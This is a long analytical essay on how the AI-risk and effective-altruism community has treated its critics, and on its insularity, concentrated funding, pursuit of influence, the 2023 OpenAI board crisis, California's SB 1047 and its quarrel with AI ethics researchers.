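The commenters' anger is easy to understand, since someone who expects an AGI project to kill everyone will struggle to treat the person running it as merely mistaken. Goertzel pointed out that, by the same logic, people who delay a machine that could cure diseases are killing his grandmother. Neither accusation is evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. The abuse did not silence Goertzel, who had his own company, but a junior researcher with similar doubts might have read those comments and decided to keep quiet.

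The graduate student who had accused Yudkowsky of increasing existential risk is a less clear case. In another post, *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, the student wondered whether Yudkowsky suffered from "extreme delusions of grandeur" and saw unsettling parallels between LessWrong and the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand. Yudkowsky had neglected to answer when the student pressed him about his view of his own importance.

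A donor who had been a visiting fellow at SIAI replied to the post politely and at length. The donor agreed that SIAI had public relations problems, said that its staff often discussed them, and objected that the student who wrote the post had treated Yudkowsky as if he were the whole institute. The donor also mentioned an essay in which Yudkowsky acknowledged that some people were more capable than he was. The student had not seen the essay, found it reassuring, and amended the post.

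The next month the student published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, a list of eight mistakes. They included writing while upset, making personal criticisms without good enough reason, not showing drafts to a supporter of the institute, and starting the series during SIAI's annual conference, when its staff were too busy to respond. Long conversations with Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at SIAI, had revealed that the student misunderstood some of its work and policies. The student had also praised charities in poor countries without explaining why, so readers suspected a hidden agenda. The student wrote that these mistakes had "damaged my credibility" with some of the people the posts were meant to influence.

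This looks mostly like vigorous disagreement that made a critic more accurate. But most of the eight mistakes concern manner or timing, so there is some truth in the more suspicious reading that the community taught the critic to apologise for tone. A critic who must consult supporters, add praise, pick the right week and lead up gently to the conclusion has far more work to do than an admirer, and some useful critics won't bother. Still, almost any group would react badly to an amateur diagnosis of its founder, so the episode is weak evidence of how this one treats criticism in general.

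### Critics who got an answer

Holden Karnofsky's criticism of SIAI was much better received. He was then running GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In June 2010, GiveWell's blog published his view that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that SIAI was not a strong choice for donors (GiveWell 2010). Two years later he set out his objections in full in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which he posted on LessWrong, a forum closely tied to the institute.

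Karnofsky thought that SIAI was badly run and that its approach might make the risks worse. He also accused it of neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps is a tool because it works out a route and leaves the driving to a person, whereas an agent would act on its own plan. If advanced AI could remain a tool, much of the danger that SIAI described might never arise.

Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky's objections were generally either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not clearly answered in the institute's writing. He said it had once known little about running a charity. When he became executive director and telephoned its advisers, most said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run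 it had not succeeded either. He also thanked Karnofsky publicly before disputing the argument about tools. Several readers were delighted with the critique, and one said Karnofsky was the kind of person the institute desperately needed to hire.

Much of the institute's reform had begun before the critique. Muehlhauser listed many changes, including consolidated bank accounts that three or four people regularly checked. He and a new director of development had arrived in September 2011, and the staff member largely responsible for tidying up the accounts had joined in December 2009. Karnofsky acknowledged that the new leaders were trying to deal with some of his complaints. The critique did produce detailed public answers to questions that SIAI's own writing had left open.

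The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, stayed in contact with its critic Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him discussing the institute's plans with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser that October. Karnofsky later came to take AI risk much more seriously.

Some of his criticisms have held up better than others. SIAI conceded the ones about management. The distinction between tools and agents looks weaker now that developers routinely turn language models that answer questions into agents. In the 2012 comments, a system administrator described doing the same with ordinary software. Once a program answered a question reliably, he let it act without him. SIAI benefited from hearing both criticisms, since the one about tools and agents forced it to explain why it thought the distinction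 offered so little safety.

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the judgement of the movement's best-known thinker. Yudkowsky had recently written as if human extinction were virtually certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, warned readers not to take this on trust. Exaggerated fear, he thought, could distort the community's priorities, make its members anxious and make it look irrational, cultish or even threatening. His evidence was a series of Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts:

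- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected it to cause extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010".
- In a 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a breakthrough with very little computing power, whereas the progress since then has required enormous amounts.

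Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and put the chance that he would need to correct something in the post at about 50%.

Commenters offered many corrections. Some thought it unfair to use the early essays, because Yudkowsky's website asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or before as the work of a different person. Another researcher downvoted the post and argued that people who do original work will have mixed records, and that cautious people often avoid errors by making no large claims. This researcher also doubted that the exact figures mattered much, because few decisions about grants would change if Yudkowsky was 90% sure of a claim and ought to have been 45% sure.

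A defender of Garfinkel's post replied with the example of work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, this work matters only in the one case in 10,000 where AI does not. If the risk from AI is below 50%, the work matters in more than half of cases, which makes it over 5,000 times as valuable. A funder who simply adopted Yudkowsky's confidence would therefore abandon work that a funder with a moderate estimate would support.

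Garfinkel then wrote a long account of his mistakes. He said that he had not properly defended his claim about how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve, that he should have explained how he chose his examples, and that one of them should perhaps be removed. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The disagreement was vigorous, and it improved both sides' arguments.

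In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the models behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. The main complaint was that an assumption about accelerating progress largely determined the result, regardless of the data. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied publicly, conceding some of the errors and defending the overall approach.

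### Pressure before publication

The most serious allegations concern what happened before a criticism appeared. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, published *Democratising Risk*, a paper on the study of existential risk. They argued that the field had grown up around a "techno-utopian" outlook that few people share, one that places a very high value on advanced technology and vast future populations. They also argued that its researchers had built those values into their definition of existential risk, and that a small, unrepresentative group was making choices on behalf of everyone. Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider range of approaches and more democratic control.

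In a forum post accompanying their paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that many effective altruists had read drafts carefully and improved them. Others accused them of poor scholarship and bad intentions. Some, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication because they feared that criticising central figures would cost people in the field their funding. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. They said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

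If this account is accurate, they were punished socially, and an attempt to suppress their paper failed. Outsiders can't check most of it, because the conversations were private and the post gives only one side. Some reviewers may have thought the paper was weak, and advising a colleague not to publish a weak paper isn't suppression. Fear of a funder's reaction is different, because it would be just as much a reason not to publish a good paper. It can also keep people quiet without the funder doing anything, particularly in a field where most of the money comes from a few sources.

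William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, replied under the post that it pained him to hear what had happened, and he offered to help fund critical work. In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. This was a real attempt to reward critics, although a prize is small compared with a career. In January 2023 a group of effective altruists anonymously published a long critique, *Doing EA Better*, which said that people who criticized openly could lose jobs and grants.

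The critics who had the easiest time did not depend on the people they criticised. Karnofsky ran his own organisation, and SIAI had reason to want his good opinion because he advised donors. The people Garfinkel criticised did not control his salary. Cremer and Kemp, who reported the heaviest pressure, worked in a field that relied on the funders their colleagues were afraid of offending. With so few cases this pattern could be chance, but it suggests that a junior researcher with Karnofsky's opinions could not count on the warm reception his critique received.

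The movement upvoted Karnofsky's critique and paid prizes to its critics, which counts against the charge that it is hostile to criticism. This evidence cannot settle the question, because people who decided to say nothing left no record. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* made the same point about censorship, arguing that the basilisk ban is famous because it failed and that if bans usually worked, nobody would hear of them. The visible record could therefore make the movement look more tolerant than it is, because it leaves out critics who kept quiet, or clumsier at suppression than it is, because it leaves out the attempts that succeeded.

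Anonymous surveys could fill part of this gap. Researchers would need to ask current and former members whether they had held back a criticism in the past year, what it was and what they were afraid of. Independent readers could then judge whether the movement had missed anything useful. People who don't trust a promise of anonymity could answer a list question. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I have held back a criticism for fear of losing a job or grant". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of the second group have held back a criticism for that reason, and no individual has had to admit it.

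A survey of this kind measures fear, which may be mistaken. An independent auditor could check this by using funding records to compare how often grants went to applicants who had publicly criticised the funder or its favourite ideas and to applicants with similar qualifications and proposals who had not. The records would not include people who never applied because they expected a refusal, so the survey would have to ask about them too. The fear would be justified if critics received fewer grants than equally good applicants. If critics received grants as often as anyone else but many researchers still kept quiet, funders could ease the problem simply by publishing the figures.

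## Insularity, concentrated funding and the pursuit of influence

People in a network can mislead one another even when nobody is afraid to speak. If they read the same essays, take advice from the same few people and apply to the same funders, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and each will take the others' agreement as confirmation. Money and talent may then go to the wrong research. Outsiders who notice these close ties may also discount what the community says, including the parts that are right.

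### How agreement can mislead

Suppose eleven researchers each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they think independently and go with the majority, they will be right about 92% of the time. If ten of them adopt the eleventh's opinion, the group will be right only 70% of the time. It will also look more convincing, because it will always be unanimous, whereas the independent thinkers will often split seven to four or eight to three.

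Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible, but it becomes dangerous when people lose track of how few independent judgements a consensus is based on. Jargon makes this mistake harder to notice. A newcomer who learns to ask for someone's "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, also learns a way of framing the problem, and may assume that a critic who frames it differently hasn't understood it.

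Many researchers assume that any sufficiently capable AI system will resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a drive to survive. Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the field has adopted this assumption without examining it. Animals got those traits from an evolutionary struggle that AI systems have not been through. Drexler may be wrong about where AI is heading, but a researcher who had only talked to people who share the assumption would have trouble judging whether he is.

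Funding can narrow opinion in a similar way. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article in Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. A small circle of like-minded donors pays for much of the training of new researchers, who often go on to live with, work with and date other members of the field. Young researchers can see which topics lead to grants and jobs, and they choose accordingly without anyone having to threaten them.

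Transformer gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so rediscover existing methods. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work in the area. This doesn't prove that the money was wasted, since research often disappoints, but a field with more independent funders would probably have supported a wider range of research.

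### What members say

Members of the community recognise much of this. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, including company researchers, academics and the protest organiser Holly Elmore, and asked each whether the community had made any big mistakes.

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
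| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the public | 6 |
| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into existence | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting policy and public opinion | 3 |

The interviews were loosely structured, so some people may have agreed with a complaint that never came up in their conversation. McLean's sample was not representative, and asking about mistakes invites criticism. The interviewees also disagreed about the remedy. One reader pointed out that the list looks like two camps complaining about each other, one wanting the movement to be less extreme and the other wanting it to be less friendly with AI companies.

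The eight who mentioned insularity meant different things by it. Two thought the community had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, the study of present harms such as discrimination by algorithms, although both fields want independent testing of AI systems. Two wanted more contact with universities, and two said computer scientists undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, for instance, objected to treating "human values" as a fixed list that everyone shares, since social scientists think people continually produce norms by dealing with one another. Ajeya Cotra thought some organisations, such as MIRI, had been too secretive about their results, so few outsiders could correct them.

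Some apparent mistakes were reasonable when people made them. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work on the grounds that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. He now thinks the best work is all empirical.

### Evidence from outside

Sociologists and other outside researchers have studied the network too. The best-known account is by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Shazeda Ahmed began the research with four colleagues at Princeton in 2022, when FTX's charitable fund was pouring money into the field. They used the fund's grants as a starting point for working out who did AI safety work, and then examined four activities:

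- building a community through web forums and career advice
- forecasting the progress of AI
- research on AI safety
- prize competitions

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" concludes that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future) and people worried about existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its activities reinforce one another. A student might join a campus group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follow the forums, take a job at an AI company and end up writing the kind of research that the next student reads. Members who move into government, universities and companies take the community's assumptions with them.

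Money also draws in people who do not share those assumptions. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast interview, Ahmed described computer science professors who had not looked into the donor's wider aims before accepting grants to free them from a term's teaching. Others told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

This explains how the community's beliefs spread but doesn't show whether they are true. Medical students also read a shared canon, learn a special vocabulary and find jobs through people they know, and most of what they learn is correct. These practices are more worrying in a field with few ways to catch its errors. On another podcast, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that community members post work on forums without peer review and rapidly build on one another's posts.

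People in her own field also seem to find it easier to get a fair hearing among those who already share their concerns. The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose editors told Hendrix that the contributors had struggled to publish such work elsewhere. The contributors reviewed one another's papers in a process one editor called "supportive".

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, measured the separation between the two fields. It mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of collaborations were within a single field, whereas random pairing between groups of these sizes would give about half. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields.

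Safety and ethics researchers both collaborate mostly within their own field. About 74% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68%. The study classified authors by keywords, and about half of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Many of the "safety" authors probably work on the reliability of ordinary software and have nothing to do with the AI-risk community. The study also leaves out forum posts, where members of that community are most likely to be talking only to each other.

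Better checking of research would limit the damage that close ties within the field can do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Reviewers would score papers against the code, and researchers could disclose dangerous or commercially sensitive results to a limited audience instead of withholding them. The code certifies only that others can check how researchers reached a claim, not that any AI system is safe.

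In a pilot study, Navaie looked for independent verification in ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Nine did discuss their own limitations. Navaie coded all the papers himself and acknowledges that the true rate of verification could be as high as 28%. The test is also hard to pass, because a new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to attempt. Without a comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, the result can't show that insularity is to blame.

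### What closeness made possible

Few outsiders would have funded this research in its early years. The computer scientist David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment, the attempt to make AI act according to human values, as "very fringe". Government science agencies still have limited interest in it. For a long time, the field would probably have barely existed without a few committed donors.

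A close-knit community also saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compared to three years in other fields. Alex Altair, who had recently been hiring for a small research team, found it much easier to consider someone he knew than to vet a stranger. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, saving months could matter more than avoiding some errors.

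In 2010 the AI-risk community could defend its insularity by saying that nobody outside was listening. That defence is weaker now. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and university departments have plenty of students who want to work on safety. Some researchers outside universities had an audience beyond the community but did not want it. When Krueger asked them why they didn't publish in mainstream venues, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

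### Ngo's argument about power

A close network with money and a sense of urgency will usually look for influence as well. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, argued that the AI-risk community does this in a way that provokes resistance:

1. The community is "structurally power-seeking". It raises large sums, seeks influence over governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants, keeps some research secret and recruits students. These activities increase its power whether or not its members are selfish.
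2. It does this more than most advocacy groups, because its members focus on results, feel a heavy and urgent responsibility, and concentrate on elites.
3. People resist anyone who appears to be gathering power. They give little weight to good intentions, because they cannot check them and because selfish people claim them too.
4. As AI becomes more important, more people will compete to control it, including some who are extremely good at winning such struggles.
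5. Strategies that depend on gaining power will therefore become harder to carry out. The community should concentrate on informing the public, preventing anyone from acquiring too much power, and helping competent decision-makers whether or not they already worry about AI.

Ngo did not think that the community should always avoid resistance, since avoiding it can do more harm than the bad publicity. He worried more about people believing that they must personally ensure a good outcome, because this belief tempts them to control everyone who might spoil the plan. When their attempts backfire, they become more anxious and try to take even more control.

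The activities he listed are real, but nobody has measured whether other movements seek less power. A commenter asked whether he was sure that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society sought less. He replied that movements differ in too many ways for a simple comparison, and that he was relying on the features that set this one apart. Another commenter mentioned the Gates Foundation, which influences dozens of governments and attracts other billionaires' money. The foundation has kept its influence, although it has also become the subject of conspiracy theories.

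Some readers objected that Ngo had lumped together organisations that distrust each other. Open Philanthropy, for example, could not recommend grants to Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, because Open Philanthropy's main donor did not want to fund that part of the community. Ngo compared the objection to an Episcopalian explaining that he had nothing to do with the Baptists, when an outsider would see two churches with overlapping congregations and many of the same aims.

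The weakest part of the argument is the claim that gathering power causes resistance. Polluters would object to paying for their pollution however modestly environmentalists asked. Similarly, a company that expects a safety law to cost it money has a reason to fight that law whoever proposes it. In a later review of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a reader argued that AI safety would have become a partisan issue in the United States once voters cared about it, even if its advocates had behaved more cooperatively.

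Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post, and several readers found it odd for an employee of a company seeking enormous power to complain about its critics' ambitions. He replied that everyone already expects companies to seek power. That is a fair reason to write about the critics, but his advice would also have helped his employer.

### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit controlled the company at the time, and its directors owed their duty to the organisation's mission, not to investors. Two of the four directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for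 Microsoft, and Sutskever changed sides. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

Many people concluded that effective altruists had staged a coup out of fear of AI. The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. The board had explained so little that there were few competing explanations.

Evidence that has emerged since mostly points to a loss of trust. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm reviewed the decision and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, attributed it to a breakdown in the relationship between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In May 2024, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter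 and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In testimony that became public in 2025, Sutskever described a long memo he had written for the directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

Toner and Sutskever had voted to remove Altman and so had reason to justify themselves, while OpenAI published its summary of the review after he had returned. Even so, according to all these accounts, the directors had stopped trusting him. This still mattered for safety, because directors cannot supervise safety work if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about it.

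People connected to the movement held formal power over a leading AI company and lost it within days of using it, which fits Ngo's argument. But directors with no interest in AI risk would probably have faced much the same revolt, because the employees had a popular leader and were expecting to sell shares at a high price. The directors' failure to explain themselves did more damage than their connections, because it allowed others to present a dispute about honesty as the work of a sect. It is uncertain how much influence they lost, since Toner says Altman had already been trying to push her off the board.

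### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would direct lawmakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and rules that suited the largest AI companies. Horizon said it did not tell its fellows what to think.

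Jacob Metcalf, an editor of the special issue that included Ahmed's paper, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but he did not say where the figure came from. He asked how many other views might get a hearing without the fellowships.

For decades, outside groups have paid for experts to work in Congress. Two months after its first report, Politico revealed that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund AI fellows through a scientific society. If paying for fellows counts as seeking power, then these companies were also seeking it.

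The stronger complaint is that funding is concentrated. A senator's aide might hear the same advice from a fellow, a think tank and a university researcher without realising that one donor supports all three, and so count one opinion as three.

It is hard to tell how much Horizon's fellows influenced policy, or how much the publicity hurt them. In May 2024 a group of senators published a plan for AI that drew attention mainly for its emphasis on innovation, but Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw the community's influence in the plan's section on guarding against risks. The publicity did not keep fellows out of Washington, since Horizon continued to place them there after the reports.

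### The fight over SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, in February 2024. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued developers whose failures led to catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

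Opponents of the bill also made an issue of who was behind it. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, an essay by one opponent, emphasised that billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had backed the safety movement. It also argued that supporters had replaced their original science-fiction reasoning with familiar arguments about terrorism, social media and party politics.

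Ngo thought safety advocates had partly brought the conflict on themselves. Some had called for limits on open models, which anyone can download and modify. In his view, this helped turn a loose group of online enthusiasts for faster AI into an organised political force and won them sympathy from libertarians who would not otherwise have sided with them. Others replied that people who want technology to advance as fast as possible were bound to clash with people who want to slow it down. Both views could be right, since the calls for limits may have made an unavoidable clash start sooner and involve more opponents.

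Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. None of his stated reasons concerned the movement's donors. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, and would have had commercial reasons to do so whoever had written it. In September 2025 Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, which mainly required developers to publish information about safety. It followed groundwork by a panel of experts that Newsom had convened.

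The later law is evidence against the idea that the first fight had made the movement's proposals politically unacceptable. It also gives some support to Ngo's advice about legitimacy, because the law followed a public process that the movement did not run. But it required much less of companies, which alone might explain why it passed.

### Industry money in 2026

Companies and investors have since put far more money into politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025, ahead of the 2026 congressional elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political funds.

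Ngo predicted this in 2024, when he wrote that people who are very good at winning power struggles would join the contest over AI. It is weaker evidence that the community's own behaviour brought them in. The prospect of costly rules led the cryptocurrency industry to spend more than $100 million on the 2024 elections, with Andreessen Horowitz again among the main donors, even though no network of effective altruists was campaigning to regulate it.

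Supporters of regulation also have a wealthy backer. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation made the contest less one-sided, but candidates who benefit from it can expect their opponents to accuse them of working for one AI company against the others. The White House adviser David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would suit it.

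## Sectarian framing

Sectarian framing means describing people who disagree with a movement as a camp that is blind, corrupt or evil, opposed by a camp that sees the truth. Critics of the AI-risk community think that this framing loses it allies. In their view, researchers who might have helped with testing or regulation stop listening when they are called deniers or villains, and onlookers with no opinion about AI pick the side whose members they already like.

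### What counts as sectarian

Alarm alone does not make a belief sectarian. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of the book Yudkowsky co-wrote, makes a claim about machines, and a reader can reject it without having to accept an insult. Criticism of a company's conduct is a separate case. When OpenAI's directors accused Altman of not being candid with them, the accusation concerned what he had told them, and documents could in principle have disproved it.

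Disagreements about priorities are harder to classify. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats harm to Black people, quotes two examples. When Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton about the language-model risks that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had described, he answered that machines replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that other issues would cease to matter once everyone was extinct. Both men ranked one danger above others without calling people who disagreed fools or frauds. Someone who has spent a career working on discrimination may still hear contempt in such statements, so they can alienate allies without being sectarian.

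A speaker frames a dispute in a sectarian way when they attribute all disagreement to some defect in the other group, even if they do so politely. A rude speech is not sectarian if the speaker accepts that an informed and decent person could reach the opposite conclusion. Such an accusation can be true. Tobacco companies, for example, did mislead the public about cigarettes, but evidence of deceit has to come from something other than the company's disagreement.

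Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, shows why tone is a poor guide to whether a framing is sectarian. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls people who doubt the danger of AI very smart, ethical and otherwise wonderful. He sorts their objections into six groups and answers many of them. But he also borrows vocabulary from the dispute over climate change, using "AI risk denial" to mean rejecting what he takes to be the scientific consensus about the danger, or doubting it without good reason. He applies the term most firmly to people who see no danger even in existing systems. He accepts that doubts about future superintelligent machines can count as "skepticism", because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a machine.

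Yampolskiy then says that some sceptics lack expertise, some are experts in the wrong branch of AI, and some are professional sceptics. Others have not read the literature or have met only weak versions of the arguments, and the rest have a financial interest or a psychological bias. He does not include anyone who has read the best arguments and found them unconvincing. He thinks an intelligent person could hardly study that literature and remain unconvinced. By the test above, this part of his paper is sectarian.

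The comparison with climate denial also assumes that there is an expert consensus to reject. Yampolskiy points to open letters with thousands of signatures, but he defines scepticism as doubt about the consensus of the AI safety community, most of whose members joined because they were worried. He acknowledges that most mainstream AI researchers had been sceptical. Climate deniers reject the conclusions of most climate specialists, so the two cases were close to opposites when he wrote. He replies that knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert on its safety, which has some force. He also replies that scientific majorities have been wrong before, for instance about continental drift, but a climate denier could say the same.

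Some of the remedies he collects, such as damaging the reputations of prominent people who spread misinformation, would punish honest doubters along with dishonest ones. But he also treats both camps as fallible. He credits early sceptics with restraining wild predictions about AI, admits that he would gain if his own field flourished, and suggests that juries of scientists from other disciplines judge particular claims. He was also responding to real abuse from the critics he quotes, who had called the worriers luddites, paranoid and "quasi-sociopathic".

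### Stigma as a strategy

In May 2023 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), predicted that the public would come to see AI researchers as evil. Job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would set off the anger, which would then cut off four things the industry needs:

- *Talent*: researchers would lose friends, spouses and status, and would move to other kinds of computing.
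- *Money*: investors would avoid AI companies as many already avoid tobacco and weapons.
- *Suppliers*: lawyers, banks and landlords would refuse their business.
- *Legal freedom*: governments would find it easier to agree on bans, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War.

*A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* rules out violence as almost always counterproductive and takes no position on whether the backlash would be good. Predicting that other people will divide the world into good and evil is different from doing so oneself. However, a note on the LessWrong copy says the author would probably end up recommending such a backlash to reduce the risk of extinction.

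The author has since urged people worried about AI to denounce those who lead, staff, fund and defend the industry as evil and as traitors to their species. This includes staff who take safety jobs at the companies. After a period of shame and ostracism, they could redeem themselves by exposing their former employers. This is clearly sectarian framing, and there is a serious argument for it. Ordinary people judge persons as well as actions. If someone claims that a company is endangering every child on Earth and then chats amiably with its engineers at parties, listeners will conclude that the claim is insincere. The author adds that a decade of friendly persuasion has not slowed the companies down.

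Other members of the community objected that good people can do terrible work. They were willing to call the work evil but not everyone who does it, partly because a person who has been condemned outright cannot easily change their mind gradually. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the tactic's targets, said it gave no reason to engage with the people who used it. The researcher also found the comparisons with Nazi officials in the same discussion abhorrent. This is one reaction from someone with a stake in the matter, but the stigma has to influence people like this researcher if it is to work.

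Stigma could also change who does the work. Marginal Revolution's *A brief observation on AGI risk and employee selection (from my email)* (2023) passes on a reader's argument that thoughtful, public-spirited people are the most likely to leave a disgraced field. For example, a field might have 100 researchers, of whom 60 are careful about safety and 40 are not. If stigma drove out half of the careful ones and a tenth of the others, 30 careful and 36 careless researchers would remain. The field would be a third smaller, which should slow it down, but the careful share would have fallen from 60% to 45%.

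The value of that exchange depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the speed of progress or from the carelessness of the people in charge. The essay on moral backlash gives some support to the reader's worry. According to the essay, long-stigmatised fields, such as research on race differences, have come to draw and keep scientists who are disagreeable and thick-skinned. If AI went the same way, the people left in the field would be those who care least what its critics think.

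### Safety and ethics

The community's oldest dispute of this kind is with researchers in AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as discrimination. The tensions were several years old by March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause made them much more prominent. Several ethics researchers, who might have welcomed slowing the industry, criticised the letter, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, for focusing on speculative dangers while companies were already harming people.

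That December, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, called the division between the two camps a false binary. They set out the stereotypes in order to reject them:

| Question | Stereotype of AI ethics | Stereotype of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main danger? | Social harms such as bias and inequality | Human extinction |
| Where does it come from? | Society | A technical problem of control |
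| Is recent progress in AI real? | Mostly hype | Yes |
| How free are developers? | Free enough to bear responsibility | Constrained by competition and geopolitics |

Ethics researchers complain that the safety camp is an insular group of highly educated, mostly white men, that it makes up probabilities without evidence, and that it ignored or belittled them for years while companies punished people for raising the same harms. Safety researchers object that their critics answer arguments with insults, dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect", and have no good reason to think future systems will stay under control.

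Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a factual disagreement. Safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build machines nobody can control, while ethics researchers tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This helps explain how an ordinary difference of opinion turns sectarian. People who are sure the danger is imaginary conclude that a clever person who keeps talking about it must have another motive, such as advertising the product's power, while people who are sure it is real put a clever person's dismissal down to ignorance or career protection.

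Researchers in both fields distrust the companies, want binding rules and worry that design flaws will become harder to fix later. Drawing on research into political conflict, Bristow and colleagues warn that when opinions on many separate questions line up into two blocs, people stereotype one another more easily and there are fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for a claim carries weight because nobody expected it from them. An ethics researcher who endorsed a safety proposal would be a surprising validator, so the movement could lose valuable support by insulting her.

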